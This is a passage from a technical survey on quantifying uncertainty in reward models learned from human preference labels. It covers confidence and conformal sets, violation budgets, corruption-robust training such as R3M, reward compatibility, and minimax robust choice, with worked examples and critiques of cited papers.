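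Liu, Lu and Sun applied the method to 42,306 comparisons made from the scores in PRISM. Annotators aged 55 to 64 had a rationality 0.283 higher than the baseline age group (interval 0.277 to 0.289). People who were somewhat familiar with language models also had higher rationality. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the comparisons as independent, although they come from only 1,500 people and some share the same scores. The interpretation is also uncertain, because people with unusual tastes can look unreliable, as in methods that estimate flip rates.

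Liu, Lu and Sun compare two answers by adding the variances of their estimated rewards, on the grounds that the answers come from different language models. But both estimates use the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated. In one of their examples, the estimated rewards are 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.14 to 1.18. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the correct half-width would be about 0.37 instead of 1.16. The correct formula applies the variance matrix to the difference in features, as in the ellipsoid, so shared errors cancel.

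They also used the intervals for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks one. The pessimistic version picks the answer whose interval has the highest lower bound. They generated up to 128 answers for each of 805 prompts and scored the chosen answers with a separate, larger reward model. The table gives the average scores for the basic version of the method.

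| Answers to choose from | Highest fitted reward | Highest lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism helped at every size, by between 0.7% and 2.2%. Across this and three other versions of best-of-N, pessimism did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, though these share the same prompts and the paper gives no error bars. The drop after 40 answers is much larger than the benefit of pessimism. Both methods increasingly picked answers whose fitted reward was too high as they had more answers to choose from. A confidence interval accounts for chance errors in the weights but not for qualities that the features miss, which may be why pessimism prevented so little of the decline.

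### Calibrating on held-out labels

Conformal prediction instead uses held-out labels to measure how often a model gives the actual label a low probability, and its guarantee for new labels holds even if the model is wrong. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build sets of rewards. It first fits a pilot model on some of the labels, then scores each held-out label by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the pilot model gave it. Less probable labels therefore score higher. With 99 held-out labels and a target coverage of 80%, the cutoff is the 80th smallest score. For a new pair, the label set contains every possible label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

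If the new label comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The label set therefore contains the new label with probability at least 80%. In general, the probability that the set misses the new label is at most a chosen level $g$. For a pair, the label set can contain A alone, B alone, both or neither.

This is a guarantee about labels, though, and nobody observes the rewards behind them. To get from one to the other, Liu, Xu and colleagues adapt an earlier method called LatentCP. They keep a reward if labels drawn from it would usually fall inside the label set:

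$$P_r(\text{label in the set}) \ge 1 - \frac{g}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed miss rate for rewards and is larger than $g$. If no reward qualifies, they keep all of them.

The confidence set misses the true reward with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever the true reward is excluded, the new label falls outside the label set with probability greater than $g/\alpha$. If the true reward were excluded on more than a share $\alpha$ of pairs, labels would fall outside their sets more than a share $g$ of the time, which the calibration rules out.

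Unlike the guarantee for labels, this one depends on the noise model. If the choice probabilities under the true reward differ from people's actual ones by $D$ on average, the theorem limits the miss rate only to

$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{D}{g}\right).$$

In the example with A, B and C, the probabilities predicted by the fitted scores differ from every observed share by 17 percentage points. If those shares were the true probabilities and the fitted scores were treated as the true reward, $D$ would be 0.17. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $g = 0.05$, the guaranteed coverage would fall from 90% to 57%.

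The theorem also assumes that the held-out and new comparisons are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the labels are independent given the outputs and their rewards. Its coverage is an average over prompts, so a method with 90% coverage overall could miss the true reward on most medical questions if it did better elsewhere. Each set concerns only the outputs in one comparison, so the theorem doesn't establish how often the whole reward function is right.

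For a pair whose label set contains only A, the rule under the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$r(A)-r(B) \ge \log\frac{\alpha-g}{g}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $g = 0.01$, A must lead by at least 2.20. But when people's choices are noisy, a label set that misses only 1% of labels will usually contain both answers, and the rule then excludes nothing. Liu, Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.30 and $g$ to 0.20 in their tests on language models, which used rankings of six answers. For pairs, these values would require only that A's lead exceed −0.69, so the confidence set would include rewards that score B above A even though the label set contained A alone. The rule determines which answer is better only if $g$ is less than half of $\alpha$.

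More labels do not shrink these sets to a point, because the limit on A's lead depends only on $\alpha$ and $g$. Liu, Xu and colleagues train a language model to do well under the worst reward in each set. They prove that the resulting bias can persist no matter how many unlabelled prompts they train on. In simulations with known rewards, the trained model's loss levelled off above zero, as the theory predicts. Without the conformal restriction, training guarded against every possible ranking, and the loss was larger at every sample size.

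On Nectar, a public dataset of ranked answers, they compared their method with standard direct preference optimization, using Qwen3-8B as the language model. They measured how many of the 720 possible rankings of six answers each trained model needed to reach a given coverage. Their method needed 2.8% fewer on average over three runs, and its accuracy on pairs was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for the standard method. The experiment shows a small gain in predicting rankings, but it does not test whether the sets of rewards contain the true reward, which is unknown for real data.

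Bayesian methods also produce sets of rewards. The researcher chooses a prior, a distribution describing which rewards are plausible before seeing any labels, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. A 95% posterior set has a 95% probability of containing the true reward, given the prior and the labels, but it need not contain the true reward in 95% of repeated studies. If each score in the three-output example has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior interval for the gap between A and B is about 0.12 ± 0.95, slightly narrower than before. With many labels and a correct model, the prior matters little and the posterior set has roughly its stated coverage. But where people have made no comparisons, the prior alone determines the set's width.

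### Certainty about a reward that does not fit

Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 comparisons for each pair of A, B and C, and the shares stay at 70%, 70% and 40%. The fitted scores don't change, but the information matrix is 100 times as large, so every interval is a tenth as wide.

| Pair | Log odds of the observed share | 95% interval, 10 comparisons per pair | 95% interval, 1,000 comparisons per pair |
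|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | −0.88 to 1.15 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.88 to 1.15 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| A over C | −0.41 | −0.75 to 1.29 | 0.17 to 0.37 |

With ten comparisons per pair, every interval contains the log odds of people's choices, but with 1,000, none does. The interval for A and C then places A firmly above C, although C won 600 of their 1,000 comparisons. A likelihood-ratio test would overwhelmingly reject the Bradley-Terry model, but a reader couldn't detect the misfit from the intervals alone.

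The likelihood-slack set has the same problem because it measures the slack from the best reward in the class. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the best reward has a log-likelihood about 170 lower than that of a model that gives each pair its own probability. The large-sample slack for two free gaps is only 3, so the set keeps a small group of rewards that all fit badly. A Bayesian posterior would concentrate on the same group.

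When no reward gives the true choice probabilities, a confidence set has no true reward to cover. As labels accumulate, the fitted reward approaches the one whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by the average loss in log-likelihood over the comparisons. The confidence set describes the uncertainty about that reward.

Robust standard errors correct one consequence of this. The usual formula assumes that the labels vary as much as the fitted model predicts. The robust formula instead uses the squared differences between the labels and the predicted probabilities:

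$$J^{-1}\Big(\sum_i (t_i-p_i)^2 z_i z_i^\top\Big)J^{-1},$$

where $t_i$ is 1 if the person chose the first output and 0 otherwise. This gives the right width for the best-fitting reward when the model is wrong. For A and C, it changes the interval from 0.27 ± 0.102 to 0.27 ± 0.104, which still places A above C.

The best-fitting reward also depends on how often people compare each pair. Suppose they compare A with C 1,000 times but A with B and B with C only 100 times each, and choose in the same proportions as before. The fitted gap between A and C is now −0.31 ± 0.12, so C scores higher than A. Both studies draw on the same people with the same preferences, but their 95% intervals for this gap don't overlap, and they rank A and C in opposite orders.

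## Tolerance methods: keeping rewards that contradict some labels

Tolerance methods need only people's choices, whereas a confidence set built from the likelihood also needs a formula for how often people choose each output. When a person prefers A to B, the label becomes the constraint $r(A) > r(B)$, and the feasible set contains every reward that satisfies all the constraints. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines "human-aligned" rewards this way.

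The feasible set contains every reward that agrees with all the labels. It is convex, meaning that any average of two rewards in the set is also in the set, and if it isn't empty, linear programming can find a member quickly. But no reward can satisfy two opposite labels on the same pair, so one such contradiction empties the set even if all the other labels are consistent.

### Four ways to relax the constraints

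Let $g_i$ be the reward gap in favour of the winner in label $i$, so a negative $g_i$ means the reward contradicts the label. The first three repairs in the table set a limit on contradictions, while the fourth scores every reward and lets the user choose the cutoff.

| Repair | Which rewards stay | Convex? | Finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation budget | Those with $g_i \le 0$ for at most $k$ labels | No | Hard in general |
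| Shortfall allowed on each label | Those with $g_i \ge -\epsilon$ for every label | Yes | Linear program |
| Limit on total shortfall | Those with $\sum_i \max(0,\,1-g_i) \le T$ | Yes | Linear program |
| Graded score | All, each with a degree of fit | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |

The table applies when each output has its own score or the reward is linear. None of these rules is convex in the parameters of a neural network.

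The thirty answers about A, B and C show that the set of rewards within a violation budget need not be convex. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C contradict 12 labels, and scores of 0, 2 and 1 contradict 14. Their average, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, ranks B over A over C and contradicts 16. A budget of 14 therefore keeps the first two rewards but rejects their average. Counting the labels a reward contradicts is easy, but finding the reward that contradicts the fewest is slow in the worst case (NP-hard).

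Allowing a shortfall of up to $\epsilon$ on each label avoids this difficulty, but the result doesn't depend on how many labels point each way. Each pair in the example has labels in both directions, so the rule keeps every reward whose gaps are at most $\epsilon$, whichever output scores higher. It would keep the same rewards if A had beaten B 9 to 1 or lost 1 to 9.

Total shortfall does take the counts into account. It adds up, over all comparisons, how far each winner falls short of a one-point lead over the loser. A reward that scores all three outputs equally has a total of 30. The lowest possible total is 28, reached when A is one point above C and B is anywhere from C's score to A's. Every reward with a total below 30 puts A above C, although C won 6 of their 10 direct comparisons, because the comparisons with B outweigh that result. But the rule doesn't determine whether $T$ should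 be 28.5 or 40.

### An older measure from economics

Economists have long faced the same problem with shoppers, whose purchases can contradict each other. In the early 1970s, Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index that measures how far a shopper's purchases are from fitting any consistent set of preferences.

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on basket A one week, when basket B would have cost $9. The next week, at new prices, she spends $10 on B when A would have cost $8. Each purchase suggests that she prefers the basket she bought, since she could have bought the other for less. The two purchases therefore contradict each other.

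The index relaxes this reasoning by counting a purchase as evidence only if the other basket would have cost less than a fraction $e$ of what she spent. The first purchase counts when $e$ is above 0.9, and the second when $e$ is above 0.8. The contradiction requires both purchases, so the largest $e$ without a contradiction is 0.9. Wasting up to 10% of her money would explain her behaviour.

Afriat's index is the smallest shortfall that, if permitted on every constraint, lets some set of preferences fit the shopper's choices. The size of this shortfall is meaningful because it is measured in money, whereas with preference labels it is arbitrary, since doubling every score doubles every shortfall. The index also measures only how inconsistent the shopper is. Her true preferences may not fit the relaxed constraints, because Afriat's method relaxes them only until some set of preferences fits.

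### Calculating a violation budget

A violation budget can have such a guarantee if a researcher can limit the flip rate beforehand. Suppose that there is one true strict order of the outputs, and that each label independently reverses it with probability at most $h$. The true order then contradicts exactly the flipped labels. Call their number $V$. With $N$ labels, its expected value is at most $hN$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far $V$ can exceed this by chance:

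$$P(V \ge hN + t) \le e^{-2t^2/N}.$$

The proof considers the average of $e^{s(V-\bar V)}$, where $\bar V$ is the expected number of flips and $s$ is any positive number. Each independent label multiplies this average by at most $e^{s^2/8}$. The probability that $V$ exceeds $\bar V$ by $t$ is therefore at most $e^{Ns^2/8-st}$, and choosing $s = 4t/N$ makes this as small as possible. Setting the bound equal to $d$ and solving for $t$ gives the budget

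$$k = hN + \sqrt{\frac{N\ln(1/d)}{2}}.$$

With probability at least $1-d$, the true order contradicts at most $k$ labels, so the set of all orders within this budget has coverage of at least $1-d$. The square-root term allows for chance variation in the number of labels the true order contradicts. It grows more slowly than $N$, so the budget as a share of the labels approaches $h$ as $N$ increases.

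For the thirty answers and $d = 0.05$, the allowance is 6.7 labels. The order A > B > C contradicts 12 labels, B > C > A and C > A > B contradict 14 each, and the other three orders contradict at least 16 each.

| Assumed limit on the flip rate | Violations allowed | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11 | None |
| 20% | 12 | A > B > C |
| 25% | 14 | A > B > C, B > C > A, C > A > B |

The three orders left at 25% differ on every pair of outputs, with at least one order putting each output ahead of the other. Raising the assumed limit by ten percentage points therefore takes the researcher from a contradiction to a complete ranking, and then to no conclusion about any pair.

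The result also depends on how the budget is calculated. Hoeffding's inequality is simple but loose. The exact binomial distribution gives budgets of 8, 10 and 12 at rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, so the set is empty at 15% and 20%, and only A > B > C remains at 25%. A researcher could also give each pair its own budget, dividing the 5% error probability by three so that all three budgets hold at once. Hoeffding's formula then allows 6 contradictions out of ten at 15% and 20%, which leaves only A > B > C, and 7 at 25%, which leaves all six orders. Each of these rules has at least 95% coverage if the assumptions hold and the researcher picks the rule before seeing which orders it keeps.

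Whether the labels are independent matters as much as the flip rate. Suppose the thirty answers came from ten people who each answered all three questions. The people are independent of one another, but someone who makes one mistake is likely to make others, so the thirty labels are not independent. The allowance for bad luck then has to grow by a factor of $\sqrt3$, which raises the budget for a 20% flip rate from 12 to 17 and leaves five of the six orders.

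### What an empty set means

If the flip rate were at most 15%, the set would be empty at most 5% of the time, so an empty set is evidence against the assumptions behind the budget. Flips may be more common than assumed or come in clusters, or people may not share a single order.

Close calls are likely to exceed the assumed limit on the flip rate. The flip rate here includes ordinary variation in people's choices, so if people choose A over B 55% of the time, 45% of the labels for that pair count as flips. Setting a limit of 15% means assuming that people choose the better output at least 85% of the time on every pair. That may be reasonable when comparing a correct answer with a nonsensical one, but it is hard to defend for two competent answers.

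Raising the budget until some order survives avoids an empty set but loses the guarantee. In the example, this gives a budget of 12 and the order A > B > C, the same result as assuming 20%. Choosing the smallest budget that leaves any order always keeps whichever order matches the most labels, however noisy they are. Suppose ten people compare A with B and each label has a 40% chance of being flipped. This method keeps the order that the majority favours, or both orders after a tie, so the true order survives only 83% of the time. With a single label, it survives 60% of the time.

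An empty set means that the labels contradict the 15% assumption. Enlarging the set only when it is empty preserves the nominal 95% coverage, because enlarging a set can't remove the true order, but that coverage still depends on the contradicted assumption. It is better to measure the flip rate separately, for example by repeating questions, and calculate a new budget from the result.

### A correction for each label

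Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use a penalty instead of a fixed budget. Their method, R3M, adds a correction $\delta_i$ to the Bradley-Terry model for each label, so that the probability of the recorded answer becomes $\sigma(g_i + \delta_i)$. A large correction makes a surprising label easy to explain without changing the reward. Training chooses the reward and the corrections together to minimise

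$$\sum_i \big[-\log \sigma(g_i+\delta_i) + \lambda|\delta_i|\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a correction. Charging for the total size of the corrections, instead of their number, keeps the problem convex when the reward is linear. For a given reward, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\!\big(\log(1/\lambda - 1) - g_i,\; 0\big).$$

R3M makes no adjustment for a label if the model gives it a probability of at least $1-\lambda$, and raises the probability of any less likely label to exactly $1-\lambda$. In ordinary training, the size of a label's loss gradient with respect to the reward gap is 1 minus the label's predicted probability, so it approaches 1 for the least likely labels. R3M caps this size at $\lambda$, which limits the influence of any single label.

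The limit also applies when labels disagree because the true gap is small, so R3M can make gaps too wide. For a pair with a true gap of 2.20 and a flip rate of 20%, the ordinary fit gives 1.05, and setting $\lambda$ to 0.28 restores the gap to about 2.2. But for a second pair with the same flip rate and a true gap of 0.41, the same setting gives 1.27, about three times the correct value. A loss that uses the known flip rate would recover both gaps.

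Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated reward is at most of the order

$$\frac{s+m}{n},$$

where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels, $m$ the number of scores to estimate and $n$ the number of labels. The corruptions can be deliberate, but their size must stay within a fixed limit. The bound shrinks to zero only if corrupted labels become a vanishing share of the data, so it doesn't do so if 10% of labels are always wrong.

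The theorem sets the penalty so high that $\lambda$ equals 1 in the formula above. Any nonzero correction then adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss, so every correction is zero and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that an ordinary fit can tolerate a few corrupted labels if the corruption is limited in size. The paper presents this as a guarantee that R3M recovers the reward and identifies the outliers, but the theorem doesn't cover R3M when its corrections are nonzero.

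Bukharin and colleagues did test active corrections. They trained three simulated robots on labels generated from known rewards, with several kinds of error. In the harshest test, they reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest true reward gaps. The table gives each robot's performance relative to training on the true reward, which scores 1.

| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah, ordinary | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, ordinary | Ant, R3M | Hopper, ordinary | Hopper, R3M |
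|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Across all error types, R3M did better in 26 of 27 settings, though the difference was often smaller than the variation between training runs. It didn't prevent a collapse when a quarter of the labels were wrong and the errors were in the clearest comparisons. It also helped when the only noise was Bradley-Terry noise, which contains no outliers to find. On Ant, for example, it raised performance from 0.79 to 0.92. Some of its benefit may therefore come from widening the gaps rather than detecting bad labels.

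Bukharin and colleagues also combined R3M with direct preference optimization on two public datasets. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the win rate against the starting model rose from 57.2% to 63.5% for dialogue and from 60.0% to 62.3% for summaries. An existing method, SLiC-HF, did about as well on dialogue (62.6%), and discarding suspicious labels did slightly better on summaries (63.2%).

R3M corrected 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, which Bukharin and colleagues take as a sign that the summary data contain more errors. Claude agreed less often with the corrected labels than with the others, so the corrections do pick out doubtful labels. But the percentages don't measure how many labels are wrong, because they depend on $\lambda$ and because even a correct Bradley-Terry model will give some honest labels a low probability.

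### Degrees of compatibility

The clearest case for replacing set membership with a degree of fit comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour instead of from comparisons. The feasible set there usually contains every reward that makes an expert's behaviour optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this set with an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and chooses the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup 0. The feasible set excludes both because the cake scores highest, although the first is nearly right and the second is badly wrong.

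They instead measure how much the expert loses, according to the candidate reward, by not behaving optimally:

$$C(r) = \max_\pi J^\pi(r) - J^{E}(r),$$

where $J^\pi(r)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J^E(r)$ is the expert's. The two candidates score 0.01 and 1. Keeping every reward with $C(r) \le \Delta$ gives the ordinary feasible set when $\Delta = 0$ and a larger set when $\Delta$ is positive. This set is convex, because $C$ is the maximum of several linear functions of the reward.

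A proof in the same paper shows how fragile strict membership in the feasible set is. An expert chooses between two actions in each of many states. The first action earns $\theta$ in every state, where $\theta$ is between −1 and 1, and the second earns 0. If the expert always takes the first action, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only $\theta = 0$ remains. Lazzati and colleagues use this to prove that, in the worst case, finding the feasible set requires observing the expert in every state. But the degree of fit hardly changes. With 1,000 equally likely states, $\theta = 1$ has a $C$ of only 0.001, and estimating $C$ does not require visiting every state.

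The same measure works for preference labels if we treat each comparison as a demonstration with two options. The loss from choosing the winner is

$$\max\big(r(y_w),\,r(y_l)\big) - r(y_w) = \max(0,\,-g_i),$$

which is the shortfall on that label without the required one-point lead. This carries over the main advantage, because one stray label among a thousand changes the average loss only slightly.

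But a reward that scores every output equally has a loss of zero on every label, just as one that values the muffin, cake and soup equally has a $C$ of zero. This uninformative reward is the best fit for the thirty answers. To rule it out, a researcher has to require a minimum lead or fix the distance between the highest and lowest scores.

Lazzati and colleagues also explain how to set the cutoff when $C$ is only an estimate. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, a cutoff of $\Delta+\epsilon$ keeps every reward whose true $C$ is at most $\Delta$, along with some whose true $C$ is as high as $\Delta+2\epsilon$. A cutoff of $\Delta-\epsilon$ admits no reward above $\Delta$ but may exclude some below it. The wider cutoff is the right one for coverage. It allows for sampling error, but choosing $\Delta$ still requires knowing how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

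### Different tolerances for different people

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far they fall short, and a reward stays in the set only if

$$\max_\pi J^\pi(r) - J^{k}(r) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k.$$

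In small environments, these conditions form a linear program. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of rewards that satisfy them all can only shrink, and demonstrators with different weaknesses can together determine the reward. In one test, twenty artificial demonstrators moved around a grid with twenty portals, and each knew how to use only one portal. Kim and colleagues measured error as how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward. It dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all twenty. The error of a standard method, which fits a single probability model to all the demonstrations, fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

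They also applied an approximate version to a small language model that had to solve arithmetic problems with five tools. Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and made errors with the rest. The learned score was higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five.

The guarantees assume that the declared limits don't exclude any of the rewards the method is meant to recover. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This may produce a useful reward, but, like choosing a budget to avoid an empty set, it doesn't ensure that the true reward is still included. They acknowledge that choosing the limits in a more principled way is an open problem.

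For preference labels, the natural counterpart is to give each annotator a separate violation budget based on their flip rate. An order would have to satisfy every budget, so a careful annotator's labels would exclude more orders than a careless one's. This makes sense if everyone is trying to report the same preference. If two careful annotators want different things, there may be no order that satisfies both budgets, or only a compromise that neither would choose.

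### A score that counts agreements

Muslimani and colleagues study a graded score that is close to a violation budget. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) compares the order a reward gives each pair with the order a person gives it. If there are no ties, it equals the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of labels:

$$\text{TAC} = 1 - \frac{2V}{N}.$$

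TAC runs from −1 to 1. For the thirty answers, the ranking A > B > C has a TAC of 0.2, so a budget of 12 violations is the same as a minimum TAC of 0.2.

Eleven specialists set eight reward weights by hand for a simulated lunar lander, and six of them saw the TAC of each set of weights they tried. Controllers trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designer had seen the TAC and 20% otherwise. The difference was statistically significant, but the estimates are rough because so few people took part.

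A small change in the scores usually leaves the number of disagreements unchanged, so gradient descent cannot minimize that number directly. Muslimani and colleagues therefore train with Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the count whose loss for one label is $1-\tanh(\alpha g_i)$. As $\alpha$ grows, this loss approaches 0 for an agreement and 2 for a disagreement.

They prove that, in this limit, flipped labels don't change which rewards are best. Let $L$ be the loss on a clean label, so that the loss on its reverse is $2-L$. If the label flips with probability $\eta$, the average loss is

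$$(1-\eta)L + \eta(2-L) = 2\eta + (1-2\eta)L.$$

If $\eta$ is below one half, this is smallest when $L$ is 0. A reward that agrees with every clean label therefore remains the best choice, even if $\eta$ varies across comparisons.

The proof requires that some reward agrees with every clean label, which is impossible if the preferences form a cycle. Suppose that in the clean labels A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with equally many comparisons of each pair. Three orders then tie for the best score. If flips affect only the labels comparing C and A, those labels have less effect on the score, and A > B > C alone scores best. The result also concerns average loss over unlimited data, and it guarantees only the order of the outputs, not the sizes of the gaps between them.

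In practice, $\alpha$ is finite, and the main effect of Soft-TAC is to ignore labels that strongly contradict the model. When the model scores the rejected option far above the preferred one, the size of the label's gradient with respect to the reward difference is close to its maximum in ordinary training, equal to $\lambda$ in R3M, and almost zero in Soft-TAC. This protects the model from gross labeling errors, but a model that starts out confidently wrong will also learn little from the labels that could correct it.

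Muslimani and colleagues found the clearest benefit in Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator. They generated 1,429 labels by preferring the faster of two laps, and trained only one weight, the reward for progress along the track. Ordinary training set the weight to 0.5, and the resulting driver averaged 277.7 seconds per lap. Soft-TAC set it to 7.0, and the resulting driver averaged 270.7 seconds. These labels contained no human inconsistency, so the experiment shows that Soft-TAC can help when a reward is too simple to fit all the labels. With human labels on three standard control tasks, Soft-TAC had better average results than ordinary training, but none of the differences in the main performance measures was statistically significant.

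### Budgets compared with likelihood slack

A violation budget requires only a limit on the flip rate, while a likelihood-slack set requires a probability for every answer. For the thirty answers, scoring all three outputs equally gives a log-likelihood only 0.13 below the best fit. This is well within the large-sample slack of 3, so the likelihood-slack set contains rewards that rank the outputs in each of the six possible orders. A violation budget that assumes a flip rate of at most 20% leaves only one order.

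The budget is more decisive because it rules out close calls, so it can be a stronger assumption than the Bradley-Terry model even though it is simpler. Under Bradley-Terry, two outputs can be almost equally good, in which case nearly half the labels will favour the worse one. A budget allows for this only if $h$ is close to one half, and at that level it keeps every order in the example.

With more labels, the two methods handle the cycle differently. Suppose each pair has 1,000 comparisons with the same shares as before. The order A > B > C then contradicts 1,200 of the 3,000 labels, but the budget for a 20% flip rate allows only 667. No order fits the budget, so the researcher learns that the assumption is wrong. The likelihood set never becomes empty, so the researcher gets no such warning from it.

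When the assumptions of both methods hold, the likelihood set is more informative because it limits the sizes of the reward gaps between outputs as well as their order, while a budget limits only the order.

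## How large a set can be and still guide a decision

With a 25% limit on the flip rate, three orders of A, B and C remain possible, and no pair is ranked the same way in all three, so the set doesn't help in choosing an answer. But a set of very different rewards can still guide a decision if they all lead to the same choice. Whether a set is too large therefore depends on the decision.

### Three measures that can disagree

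The diameter of a set is the largest disagreement between any two of its members. Since comparisons leave a constant free for each prompt, it makes sense to measure disagreement in reward gaps:

$$D = \max_{r,r'\in\mathcal R}\ \max_{y_1,y_2}\ \Big|\,[r(y_1)-r(y_2)] - [r'(y_1)-r'(y_2)]\,\Big|.$$

A second measure is the share of pairs that every member of the set ranks the same way. The third is the worst loss, which is how much less reward a choice could earn than the best choice if the least favourable member were true.

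| Set of rewards | Diameter | Pairs ranked alike | Worst loss of the best single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 10, while B and C score 5 and 0 in either order | 10 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| A win scores 9 to 11, a safe outcome 0 and a loss −10 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 |
| The three surviving orders, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 | 1.5 | 0 of 3 | 1 |

The first set has the largest diameter, but A is the best option under every member, so picking A loses nothing. In the second set, the decision is whether to take the gamble that Knox and colleagues describe, which is equally likely to win or lose. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same under every member, but taking the gamble is better under some and worse under others, so either choice could lose 0.5. The third set has the smallest diameter and the largest worst-case loss.

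A small diameter $D$ limits the loss from a wrong choice. Suppose someone picks the output that one member $r'$ scores highest, but another output scores higher under the true reward $r$. Under $r'$, that other output scores no higher than the chosen one. The difference between the two outputs' scores changes by at most $D$ from $r'$ to $r$, so the loss is at most $D$. But a large diameter doesn't show that the loss is large.

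In a larger dataset, the share of pairs that all reward models in the set rank the same way can be misleading. If 99% of pairs compare a competent answer with nonsense, the models may rank all of those the same way but differ on every pair of competent answers, and those are the choices a developer has to make.

### The loss that no choice can avoid

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) base a general method on the worst loss in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that the true reward satisfies. For instance, an error-free preference for one trajectory over another rules out rewards that give the first a lower total. The feasible set $\mathcal R$ contains the rewards that satisfy all the constraints.

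They describe the use of the reward, which they call the application, by a set of possible choices and a loss $L(r,x)$, the cost of choice $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. For someone planning in a new environment, $x$ is a policy and the loss is how far it falls short of the best policy there. For someone who wants to know how much better one output is than another, $x$ is a number and the loss is its distance from the true gap. The robust choice has the smallest worst loss, and the value of that loss is the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application:

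$$I = \min_x\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ L(r,x).$$

Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless only if every compatible reward leads to the same decision. A single reward that leads to a different decision breaks this condition, even if the wrong choice would lose very little. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the difference with two candidate rewards for three actions. One gives the actions 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives them $1-\Delta$, 1 and 0. The best action depends on which reward is true, but someone who takes the first action loses at most $\Delta$. Lazzati and Metelli say an equal mixture of the first two actions is even better. This is wrong when $\Delta$ is small, because the mixture loses 0.5 if the first reward is true. The mixture with the smallest worst-case loss takes the first action with probability $1/(1+\Delta)$ and loses at most $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$. For $\Delta = 0.1$, that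 means taking the first action 91% of the time and losing at most 0.09.

Estimating one reward gap is the simplest case. Suppose the set allows any gap from $m$ to $M$. A guess of $x$ could be wrong by $x-m$ or by $M-x$, and the larger of these is smallest when they are equal. The best guess is therefore the midpoint, and the worst error is half the width:

$$x = \frac{M+m}{2}, \qquad I = \frac{M-m}{2}.$$

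When A won 74 of 100 comparisons and up to 10 labels could be corrupt, the reward gap lay between 0.58 and 1.66, ignoring sampling error. The midpoint, 1.12, could be wrong by at most 0.54. The gap that fits the labels best, 1.05, could be wrong by 0.61, and an arbitrary choice at the top of the set could be wrong by 1.08. If the question is only which output is better, the labels' uninformativeness is zero, because A has the higher reward throughout the interval.

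### Why the best single reward may lie outside the set

Most reward-learning methods pick one reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli show that the safest reward to act on need not be in the set. Suppose one candidate gives actions X, Y and Z scores of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Acting on either reward loses 1 if the other is true, whereas taking Z loses 0.5 in both cases. To make a planner choose Z, a reward must score Z above X and Y, which neither candidate nor any average of the two does. Such a reward contradicts the evidence about Z, so it is useful for making a safe choice but doesn't estimate what anyone wants. A developer who can choose actions directly doesn't need it, since tossing a coin between X and Y also limits the expected loss to 0.5.

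How much the robust choice helps depends on the loss. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do, the robust choice can at best halve the worst error that could result from choosing an arbitrary member. For straight-line distance between rewards, it reduces that error by at least 29%.

Considering every reward that fits the labels, instead of acting on an arbitrary one, can eliminate the loss from choosing an action. Suppose the labels establish that no answer is better than A, and that all scores lie between 0 and 1. A reward that scores every answer equally fits these constraints, but someone who acts on it might pick an answer worth 0 when A is worth 1. Picking A would have lost nothing under any reward that fits the labels.

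### What Rob-ReL can do

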